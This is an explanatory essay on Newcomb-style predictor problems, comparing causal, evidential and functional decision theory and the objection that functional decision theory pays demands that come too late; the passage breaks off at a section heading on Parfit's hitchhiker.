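# Newcomb-style predictor problems and the objection that functional decision theory gives in to extortion that comes too late

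## Predictor problems and the theories that disagree about them

A predictor problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which someone forecasts what an agent will do and sets the agent's rewards or losses based on that forecast before the agent acts. In one example, a being can predict almost without error whether a person would cut off their own legs once alive, and it creates only people it expects to do so. Living with legs is better than living without them, and either is better than never existing. The question is whether a person who already exists and has legs should cut them off.

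Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. In a case devised by the blogger omnizoid, a being creates a person only if it predicts that the person will cut off their own legs. An agent who follows FDT, once created, cuts off their legs. Heighn defends this choice in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, arguing that the being makes its prediction by running the agent's own decision procedure, and would have created nobody if that procedure had favoured keeping the legs. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid finds this incredible and objects, "You already exist!" The being has already created the agent, and nothing the agent does now can make that more or less likely. On this view, FDT gives in to extortion that comes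 too late to have any force.

The quarrel descends from a much older one about money in boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought of the puzzle, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a being's power to predict their choices, but he gave no figure for its accuracy. Martin Gardner introduced the problem to the general public in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973, and received so many letters that he asked Nozick to read them and reply. Gardner published Nozick's reply in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

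One box holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The predictor put the million in the second box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Nozick adds that the predictor also leaves it empty if it forecasts that the agent will let a random event decide, so flipping a coin doesn't help. The agent knows all this, and the predictor has finished before the agent chooses.

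| | Forecast: only the second box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that it yields $1,000 more in every column. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems foolish to choose a dominated option. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, omnizoid (2023) adds a kindly friend who can see inside the boxes. The friend would advise taking both whatever they saw, so the agent can know the advice without asking.

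The argument for taking only the second box is that an agent who does so almost certainly gets $1 million. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and the agent gets only $1,000.

Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Thirteen writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist. Many of the one-boxers read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was a misreading, because the two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is right, since the only alternative was to leave with less.

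Other correspondents made the better objection that dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the act. In Newcomb's problem they are not, because the million is very likely to be missing if the agent takes both boxes. Nozick had considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives people a leaning towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the leaning. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because choosing academia would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice gives him evidence about his parentage but cannot change it. Nozick concluded that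 dominance reasoning fails only where the act influences the state, and he thought that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, though he found that problem less clear than the case of the two fathers.

He warned that the parallel might not settle the matter, because whatever makes one case hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. FDT's defenders use this possibility in their argument.

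### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under both standard theories, the agent should maximise expected value, the probability-weighted average of what an act might yield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the difficulty lies in interpreting "the probability of a state if one performs an act". The phrase has two natural readings, which give different probabilities in Newcomb's problem.

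Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the phrase to mean the probability of the state given that one performs the act. The agent should choose the act that, once they learn they have chosen it, gives the highest expected value. Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two in a common form. Let K stand for the facts that the act A has no causal influence on, C for the facts that it does influence, and u for the value of the outcome. Then:

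EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · Σ_C P(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

EDT and CDT differ only in the first probability, that of K, which EDT conditions on the act and CDT does not. In Newcomb's problem, K is whether the million is in the second box. K and the act together determine the payoff, so the inner sum is the matching entry in the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the predictor's accuracy, the probability p that the forecast matches what the agent does, at 0.99. With dollars standing in for value, EDT gives:

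- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even with a far less accurate predictor. The two expected payoffs are equal when p × 1,000,000 = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005, so the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Many of Gardner's correspondents had worked out this figure themselves.

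For CDT, let q be the agent's present probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy affects q but not this difference. A CDT agent who trusts the predictor and expects to take both boxes should put q at about 0.01, which makes taking both boxes worth $11,000 and taking one box worth $10,000. Taking both boxes is also worth $11,000 under EDT. The theories disagree about the value of taking one box, which this agent is not going to do. It is worth $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

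### Fixed in time, but perhaps not independent

Under FDT, an agent should choose the output of their decision procedure that would be best if it occurred everywhere the procedure runs or somebody models it, including in the predictor's forecast. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking one box.

The sentence need not involve any belief in backward causation. An FDT agent can agree that the predictor made the forecast yesterday and that no act today will alter it, but denies that the forecast is independent of how the agent chooses. Some of Gardner's correspondents confused a fixed forecast with an independent one. They said they would take both boxes if the predictor had finished before they first heard of the problem, since their deliberations could not then have affected the forecast. If the predictor was still at work while they deliberated, they would try to settle on one box, and a few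 hoped to switch at the last moment. Nozick remarked that those few underestimated the predictor. A good enough predictor foresees the switch, and can also foresee deliberation that has not yet begun.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer comparisons like the one with the two fathers in the same way. Their own example is a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion is correlated with what the agent does but, unlike the predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so in their view an agent who likes smoking should smoke. FDT's advice therefore depends on how the forecast is made in a way that EDT's does not. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who also writes as omnizoid, imagines a predictor who only checks whether the agent once had a professor who took both boxes. If that were a good guide to what people do, EDT would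 still favour one box, so long as the choice remained evidence of what was in it. An FDT agent would take both, because nobody has modelled the agent's procedure.

### Transparent boxes

With an opaque box, FDT and EDT usually recommend the same thing. A case that separates them has to let the agent see inside. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, uses a version with two transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The sums and the rule are the same as in the original problem. A demon who is very good at predicting has put a million in the right-hand box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the agent sees the million.

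A CDT agent still takes both boxes, and an EDT agent now does too. EDT favored taking one box because that choice would be evidence that the box held the million, but an agent who can see the contents gains no such evidence from choosing. In the formula, P(K | A) is 1 for "the million is there" whichever act A is, so the comparison is $1,001,000 for both boxes against $1,000,000 for one. An FDT agent takes only the box with the million. A decision procedure that took both boxes on seeing the million would probably have led the demon to leave that box empty, and FDT counts this against taking both even though the agent can see that the box is full.

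Visibility matters to the objection because a one-boxer facing an opaque box can say that they are choosing under uncertainty and going by the best odds. An agent who sees the million already knows what the predictor did, yet an FDT agent still gives up the $1,000, knowing that it will gain nothing by doing so.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe an odd consequence of EDT. Suppose experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they were, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. So it pays the dollar to stay ignorant. An FDT agent has no reason to pay, because seeing the money would not change its choice.

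### Perfect and near-perfect predictors

If the predictor is perfect (p = 1), some of these situations cannot arise. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing a million never sees it, and one who would keep their legs is never alive to decide. A defender of FDT could say that the critic is describing an agent who does not exist, and the argument would then be about whether an impossible situation can count against a theory.

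Critics therefore tend to choose predictors who are very good but fallible. The predictor in the leg-cutting case is only "almost" perfect, and Schwarz stipulates in a blackmail case that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a perfect predictor either, since in their account a flaw in the predictor's model weakens the link between prediction and action but does not remove it.

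Suppose the predictor in the transparent version is fallible, with p = 0.99. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation they might observe. Take 1,000 agents whose policy is to take only the right-hand box, whatever they see in it, and 1,000 whose policy is always to take both. In the first group, 990 see the million and leave with it, and ten see an empty box and leave with nothing. In the second group, 990 leave with $1,000 and ten leave with $1,001,000. The averages are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in the opaque version. But among agents who see the same thing, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which comparison bears on what an agent who sees a full box ought to do.

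### Two kinds of extortion

The full transparent box has the same structure as the story about the legs, but the agent has less to lose. Both are late demands, cases in which the predictor has already given a benefit or spared a harm because it forecast that the agent would give something up, and the agent must now decide whether to do so. The person in the story would give up their legs, and the agent looking at the million would give up the $1,000 in the other box.

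In a predicted-payer threat, the predictor makes a threat only if it forecasts that the agent will give in. Schwarz's blackmail case is an example. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once and is certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing would build no useful reputation. An FDT agent still refuses, because someone known to refuse would probably not have been threatened.

Both labels are only descriptive. Writers on both sides mostly argue over individually named cases and do not sort them into these two classes. The sorting is useful because FDT gives different verdicts in each class. Its followers pay the late demand and defy the threat, and critics object to both.

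## How functional decision theory ties a choice to a prediction already made

FDT uses the same method to evaluate options when a demand comes late and when a threat is made because the target was predicted to pay. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, while a CDT agent considers what would happen if it acted differently. These methods give different results only when something other than the agent's own body depends on the procedure's output, as a predictor's forecast may.

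### One function in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. Like any function, it returns the same output for the same input wherever it is computed.

Their simplest illustration replaces the predictor with a psychological twin. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. A CDT agent defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An FDT agent notices that her twin's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation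 with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box. A predictor who models the agent has something like a twin of her in their head, notes or computer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins subjunctive dependence. They give the example of two calculators that both show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The calculators would agree even if two civilisations on opposite sides of the universe had built them independently. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display writes something that depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo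 both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

This relation does not depend on the order of events. Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that even if the predictor had finished before the agent was born, the forecast would still depend on the function the agent is now computing. This dependence gives an FDT agent a reason to comply with a late demand.

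### The formula and the graph

The three theories differ in what the agent imagines when considering each act. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and E the expected value. "Argmax over a" means the act a that makes the following quantity largest. Let F(x) be a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of the agent's own procedure on observing x. In slightly simplified notation, Yudkowsky and Soares's three rules are:

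EDT: argmax over a of E[V | Act = a, Obs = x]

CDT: argmax over a of E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: argmax over a of E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a graph, a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. To apply do(Act = a), the agent sets the act to a, follows the arrows out from it to recalculate everything they lead to, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Philosophers call this an intervention.

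A CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the agent's predisposition to both the act and the forecast, but no arrow from the act to the forecast. Intervening on the act therefore leaves the forecast as it was. In an FDT agent's graph, two paths lead from the procedure's output to the payoff:

- output F → act → payoff
- output F → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payoff

An FDT agent intervenes at F, so both paths change together. With a predictor of accuracy 0.99, setting F to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT. The two theories differ in the smoking lesion case, where no arrow runs from F to the lesion, so an FDT agent who imagines smoking does not imagine a higher chance of having the lesion.

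Soares and Levinstein sum up the method as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They add that the agent still uses the theory to choose which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent has no reason to switch to taking both boxes, even when it knows that it will take one box and that the box is almost certainly full. To consider taking both, the agent has to imagine its procedure returning "both" instead of "one box", and in that imagined case the forecast is different too.

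### Transparent boxes worked through

In the transparent version, the predictor fills the right-hand box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent's graph contains two outputs, F(full) and F(empty), one for each thing the agent might see. The forecast depends on F(full) and determines what is in the box, which in turn determines what the agent sees and which of the two outputs it acts on.

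Suppose the agent sees a million dollars and the predictor's accuracy is 0.99. An FDT agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks out F(full) as the variable to intervene on, because it has seen a full box. It leaves F(empty) alone, and writes q for the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing the right-hand one empty.
2. It sets F(full) to "one box". With probability 0.99 the forecast is right, the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the forecast is wrong, the box is empty and F(empty) takes over, which is worth q × $1,000. The total is $990,000 + q × $10.
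3. It sets F(full) to "both boxes". With probability 0.99 the forecast is right, the box is empty and the agent gets q × $1,000. With probability 0.01 the forecast is wrong, the box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + q × $990.
4. It compares the totals. An agent facing an empty box loses nothing by taking both, so q should be 1, which gives $990,010 against $11,000. One box wins for any other value of q too. The agent takes one box.

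CDT and EDT agents differ from FDT agents before any of this arithmetic. Their rules contain the term "Obs = x", which restricts the calculation to situations in which the box is full, so they compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. The FDT rule has no such term. An FDT agent uses the observation only to choose which variable to intervene on, and then averages over everything that might have happened, including situations it can see did not happen.

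The whole disagreement over late demands depends on that missing term. Yudkowsky and Soares print "OBS = full" in their expression for this case but leave it out of the calculation. If the agent considered only situations with a full box, step 2 would include only the correct forecast and step 3 only the mistaken one. The totals would be $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so an FDT agent would take both boxes like everyone else.

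Schwarz noticed that step 3, oddly, gives nearly all its weight to situations in which the agent never sees a full box, and so never performs the act being evaluated. In a blackmail case, the agent may evaluate refusal entirely by considering situations in which there is no demand to refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to stop describing this as what would happen if the agent took both boxes. In ordinary English, an agent who saw the million and took both boxes would get $1,001,000. FDT instead needs the supposition that the procedure outputs "both boxes".

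An FDT agent need not believe anything false about the box in front of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios it imagines to notes on scratch paper, used to make a choice and then thrown away. The agent believes that the box is full, and it takes only that box because it does worse in the imagined scenario where it takes both and the box is empty.

### Choosing a whole policy

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a policy and then looks up what it prescribes for the situation at hand. The transparent boxes allow four policies. At an accuracy of 0.99, their expected payoffs are:

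| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The best policy prescribes one box to an agent who sees a million, just as the step-by-step calculation did.

This version is close to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, in which an agent judges policies by the probabilities it held before observing anything. The philosopher William MacAskill thought this standard led to absurdity. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tastes both and prefers hummus. The earlier probabilities favor avocado, but the person should plainly choose hummus. Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, replied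 that the best policy by those earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich the person turns out to prefer. An updateless agent uses what it learns, and usually acts as if it had updated. Its choices differ from those of an agent that updates only where its response to one observation affects what happens in situations where it observes something else, as it does when a predictor is involved.

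Yudkowsky and Soares believe that choosing policies instead of single outputs makes a difference only in dilemmas with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can tell which button is better without knowing what their decision procedure outputs in the other room. An agent that chooses a policy can pick "left in room 1, right in room 2".

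The person deciding whether to cut off their legs and the victim of a single blackmail letter don't need policies. In each case the predictor has forecast the response to the situation the agent is in, so intervening on that one output is enough. Policies matter when the other party is also choosing a plan and taking the agent's plan into account, because each side must then consider how its whole plan affects what the other does.

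### Simulations, genes and nationalities

A late demand gives an FDT agent reason to comply only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people would not involve this dependence. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might only ask where the agent comes from. The predictor might instead know how the agent chose in the past, or have painted the $1,000 box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. Such predictors could easily do better than chance, but like the predictor who asks about the agent's professor, they do not model the agent's procedure. On the natural reading, an FDT agent therefore takes both boxes.

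The creator who makes only people who will cut off their legs could predict that choice in either way. If the creator modelled the person's reasoning, an FDT agent cuts off their legs. If the creator looked for a gene that nearly always accompanies leg-cutting, an FDT agent keeps their legs, however reliably the gene predicts the choice.

MacAskill counts this against the theory. He argues that the intuitive case for taking one box never depended on the predictor's method, so a theory that recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem has lost much of its motivation. Demski is willing to take both boxes against predictors as crude as these. He distinguishes problems in which the choice is merely evidence about the box from problems in which the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, and thinks that only the latter call for one-boxing. This seems a fair reply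 for anyone persuaded by the argument from twins, since that argument doesn't apply to a gene, but it has little force for those who favour one box simply because one-boxers end up rich.

Demski adds that the dependence between choice and prediction may be partial. Suppose that one Scot in ten read a certain fairy tale as a child, and that the tale shaped how they decide. If one of these readers supposes that their own procedure gives a different output, they might have to suppose that the other readers chose differently too. That might or might not be enough to change the predictor's generalisation about Scots, but with the usual sums a small effect would be enough to favour taking one box. If supposing "one box" instead of "both boxes" raises the probability of a full box by d, taking one box gains an expected d × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is worth doing whenever d exceeds 0.001.

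Yudkowsky and Soares separate many of these cases without any theory of functions by asking whether a CDT agent would bind herself to a choice in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, because that would cause the predictor to expect one box. In the lesion case, she would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, because that would not improve her health. By the same test, she would bind herself before a simulation but not before a check of her genes or her passport. However, the test does not identify the twin case as one where an FDT agent cooperates, because a CDT agent who bound herself to cooperate would not affect what her twin does in the other room.

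### Supposing a falsehood of mathematics

Suppose the agent's procedure outputs "one box" when it sees a full box. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, this output is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. To consider the alternative, the agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it could not give. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They would like an operator that takes any statement of logic and works out what the world would be like if it were true, but they do not know how to define one. Their formula instead assumes that the agent already has a graph with the right arrows.

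Schwarz finds this worrying because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. In proofs by contradiction, mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows until they reach an absurdity. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would have to accept that if the procedure output "both boxes", the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

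An agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences. Schwarz replies that its probabilities would then break the ordinary rules, because the agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that those axioms refute. He also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gave a different answer to one problem should hold fixed its answers to all the others. If not, an FDT agent might choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem. MacAskill thinks that, since the laws of physics rest on mathematics, the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms in it, and so would not help an agent choose between boxes.

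Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people already reason about suppositions that may be contradictory. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to work out how this predictor's forecast would differ if the procedure's output did. The comparison works well for an agent who is still deliberating, because both outputs remain open to it, as the conjecture does to mathematicians. It works less well if the agent already knows what FDT recommends and must suppose otherwise.

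They also argue that CDT is in the same position, because in a deterministic world a CDT agent can perform only one act but imagines performing others. Bentham's Bulldog, following Schwarz, denies that the cases are alike. When a CDT agent imagines taking one box, it may imagine a world in which its decision procedure recommends doing so. The agent is different in that world, but no arithmetic has to be false.

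Schwarz asks why an FDT agent could not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead of supposing something about a function. Agents of each kind are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition. It seems sufficient when the predictor has examined the agent, because if the agent had been of another kind, the predictor would have examined an agent of that kind and made a different forecast. It doesn't cover the twin, who would not have reasoned differently just because the agent did. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using some other decision function. They argue that to keep the forecast in line with the choice, the agent would have to imagine every predictor of its actual function responding as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the original problem.

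FDT needs a kind of dependence that is more than correlation and need not be causal, and its defenders have not yet defined one. It cannot just ask how rich an agent would expect to be on learning that its procedure outputs A. Bentham's Bulldog shows why with a predictor that reads a gene. Learning that the procedure outputs "one box" would be good evidence of having the lucky gene, so the agent would take one box, which FDT was supposed to avoid. Restricting the question to the outputs of other algorithms does not help either. In the smoking lesion problem, an algorithm might check for the lesion and then damage the health of those who have it, and the agent would give up smoking for no benefit.

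### When two processes run the same algorithm

Even with a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would have to know which processes in the world compute its function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter, because which algorithm a machine runs depends on how people interpret its output. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same abroad as at home, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which works out each sum and then reverses its sign. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

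If that is right, then whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how one interprets the simulation's output, and so does FDT's advice. A loose standard for what counts as running the algorithm creates a different problem. Under most accounts of physical computation, a single process carries out many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and the agent would then have to suppose that its choice between boxes altered the economy.

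Bentham's Bulldog adds that hardly any predictor would run exactly the agent's algorithm. The predictor would run something that usually gives the same answer, and FDT's defenders cannot say whether that other function would have changed if the agent's function had. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a measure of similarity between functions, and that nobody has yet supplied one.

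Soares and Levinstein discuss a case that shows how much functional decision theory (FDT) depends on the judgment of the person who draws the graph. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would prefer a world without psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and would much rather live among them than die. Soares and Levinstein draw an arrow from the agent's decision procedure to whether the agent is a psychopath, because they take psychopaths to be people disposed to do such things. Given that arrow, an FDT agent does not press the button. But they note that one could also treat psychopathy as a trait that influences the agent's choices without depending on them, as a lesion does, and then the graph would have no such arrow.

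Demski replies to MacAskill that other parts of philosophy also need facts about computation. For example, anyone who thinks suffering consists in certain computations must believe there is a fact about which computations a brain performs. He agrees that a good account of these facts must not tie the agent's choice to the US economy. People who already hold a computational theory of mind will take this reply seriously, but it gives everyone else a reason to hesitate to accept FDT.

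### Sudden changes of advice

MacAskill's third difficulty concerns where FDT draws the line between predictors and other physical processes. Suppose that a lesion makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to be in that box, through a physical process that involves no prediction. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the lesion, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and therefore puts the money in. A defender of FDT would presumably now favour taking one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that the advice should depend on whether another person is involved. He also imagines a series of cases in which that person understands less and less of what they are doing, or in which the lesion itself becomes more and more complicated until it is effectively a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's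 advice.

Demski answers that every theory of this type has such switches. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their order, and nobody considers that a flaw in expected value. But the switch in MacAskill's series could be different. Suppose the process matches the agent's choice 99% of the time throughout. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more if there is no arrow from the procedure, while taking one box is worth $979,000 more if there is. If an arrow is either present or absent, a tiny change in the process shifts the comparison by $980,000.

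If dependence comes in degrees, this problem disappears. The advantage of taking both boxes shrinks gradually as the process becomes more like a model of the agent, and the advice changes when d passes 0.001, as it would in any other close decision. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe an imperfect model as weakening the link. But to say how much, they would need the measure of similarity that Soares and Levinstein admit is missing, so the strength of Demski's reply depends on how likely it is that such a measure can be found.

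### Pragmatic FDT

A version of the theory from July 2026, pragmatic FDT, does without a general account of counterpossibles or of when two algorithms are the same. The agent follows four steps:

1. Baseline: work out what a CDT agent would do and the expected value of doing it.
2. Search: look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably mirror the agent's own way of deciding.
3. Evaluate: for each such process, find the policy that would be best if adopting it also fixed what the mirroring process does. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real. For the remaining probability, count what the policy would bring in a world that takes no notice of it.
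4. Adopt or default: if the best of these policies beats the baseline, follow it. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

Two processes match if relabelling can turn one into the other. Let f be the function from the agent's observations to its acts, and g the corresponding function for the other process. The two match if there is a reversible relabelling φ such that g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. Here φ⁻¹ translates the other process's input into the agent's terms, f maps it to an act, and φ translates the result back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and switches the sign of the outputs. The calculators therefore match regardless of what the minus sign means, and an agent who knows one can work out what the other will show.

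The relabelling need not cover everything that the two processes do. Two thermostats may share no circuitry but still match in switching on the heating when the room is too cold. An agent facing her twin only needs the two of them to match in whether they cooperate. She looks for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing programs or feeding both processes a wide range of inputs and trying to make them disagree. If someone claims to predict choices, randomised trials can help show whether their forecasts follow people's decisions or only some surface trait.

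Under pragmatic FDT, an agent takes one box when the predictor simulates it. It takes both when the predictor reads a gene, even one that predicts the choice with 99.9% accuracy, because nobody could show the gene varying with the decision. The same applies to a predictor that relies on nationality. The agent would usually take both boxes against a shrewd human judge of character as well. An agent clever enough to know whether it was inside the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality. So the advice changes more than once as predictors and agents become more capable. A defender of pragmatic FDT can accept these changes by arguing that each occurs where the agent gains or loses a usable link between its choice and the prediction.

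This rules out the calculators and, in practice, the US economy, since no one has produced a relabelling between the economy and anybody's decisions that an agent could find and exploit. The border between predictors and other processes is harder to draw. Weighting by the probability that the link is real does surprisingly little to smooth this border when the usual sums are at stake. Taking one box gains $979,000 in expectation if the link is real and loses $1,000 if it is not, so the agent should take one box if it gives the link even one chance in 980 of being real. An agent who counted every slight suspicion would hardly ever fall back on CDT when a predictor was present. The search in step 2 is meant to admit only matches that are likely to be real, which keeps the fallback in use, but someone has to set the threshold, and the advice may change abruptly there. The agent must also judge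 how much testing is enough and which part of its behaviour has to match. Two agents with different skill at finding matches may get different advice in the same situation. The rule for extortion requires a further judgement, since a pragmatic FDT agent is supposed to drop the link and revert to CDT when someone tries to exploit it through extortion.

Schwarz's difficulty remains in a different form. In step 3, the agent still supposes that a process that finished yesterday gave a different result than it did. Pragmatic FDT makes this supposition a rule of the procedure, so the agent can now apply it without a theory of impossible worlds. But a CDT agent could accept that the predictor's simulation matches its own reasoning perfectly and still ask why that should matter once the simulation is over and its result is visible.

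Critics who object to paying late demands usually specify that the predictor simulates the agent, so that no one can dismiss the case by doubting that the choice is linked to the prediction. In one of Bentham's Bulldog's examples, everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor simulates the agent to find out whether they would cut off their own leg thirty years after waking. It wakes the agent only if it predicts that they would, and its predictions are right 99.9% of the time.

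## Paying after the predictor has already delivered

The sleeper in that example has already been awake for thirty years when they have to decide whether to cut off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks cutting it off would be crazy, since the chance of being awake is already 100%. But in a better-known case with the same structure, many people think the agent ought to pay.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw from a cash machine after they arrive. The driver cannot enforce payment once they are there, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. The agent promises to pay, the driver believes the promise, and they reach the city. Should the agent now go to the cash machine?

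Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should not pay the driver after being rescued, just as they should take both transparent boxes when they can see the million. An agent who follows either theory can foresee while still in the desert that they won't pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

An FDT agent pays. The driver's skill at detecting lies amounts to a forecast, because a person who knows their own mind and sincerely says "I will pay" is reporting what they will do. If death in the desert counts as zero, the two possible outputs of the agent's procedure are worth:

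- Pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Adding $1,000 to each gives $990,010 and $11,000, the totals for the transparent boxes. The $1,000 is the money in the left-hand box, which an agent can still take when the right-hand box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They suggest that people may focus on the $1,000 left behind in Newcomb's problem and on death in the desert in the other, or that it may matter that a hitchhiker who refuses to pay is betraying someone who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust, and they use the hitchhiker problem to make taking one box look less strange. But a critic can reply that if a sense of obligation makes paying the driver seem right, paying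 should seem less right in a case with no obligation.

A sense of obligation also makes it harder to tell the theories apart. CDT takes the agent's goals as given, so a CDT agent who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay the driver too. The hitchhiker case tests FDT only if the agent cares about nothing except surviving and keeping the money.

### Taking away the debt

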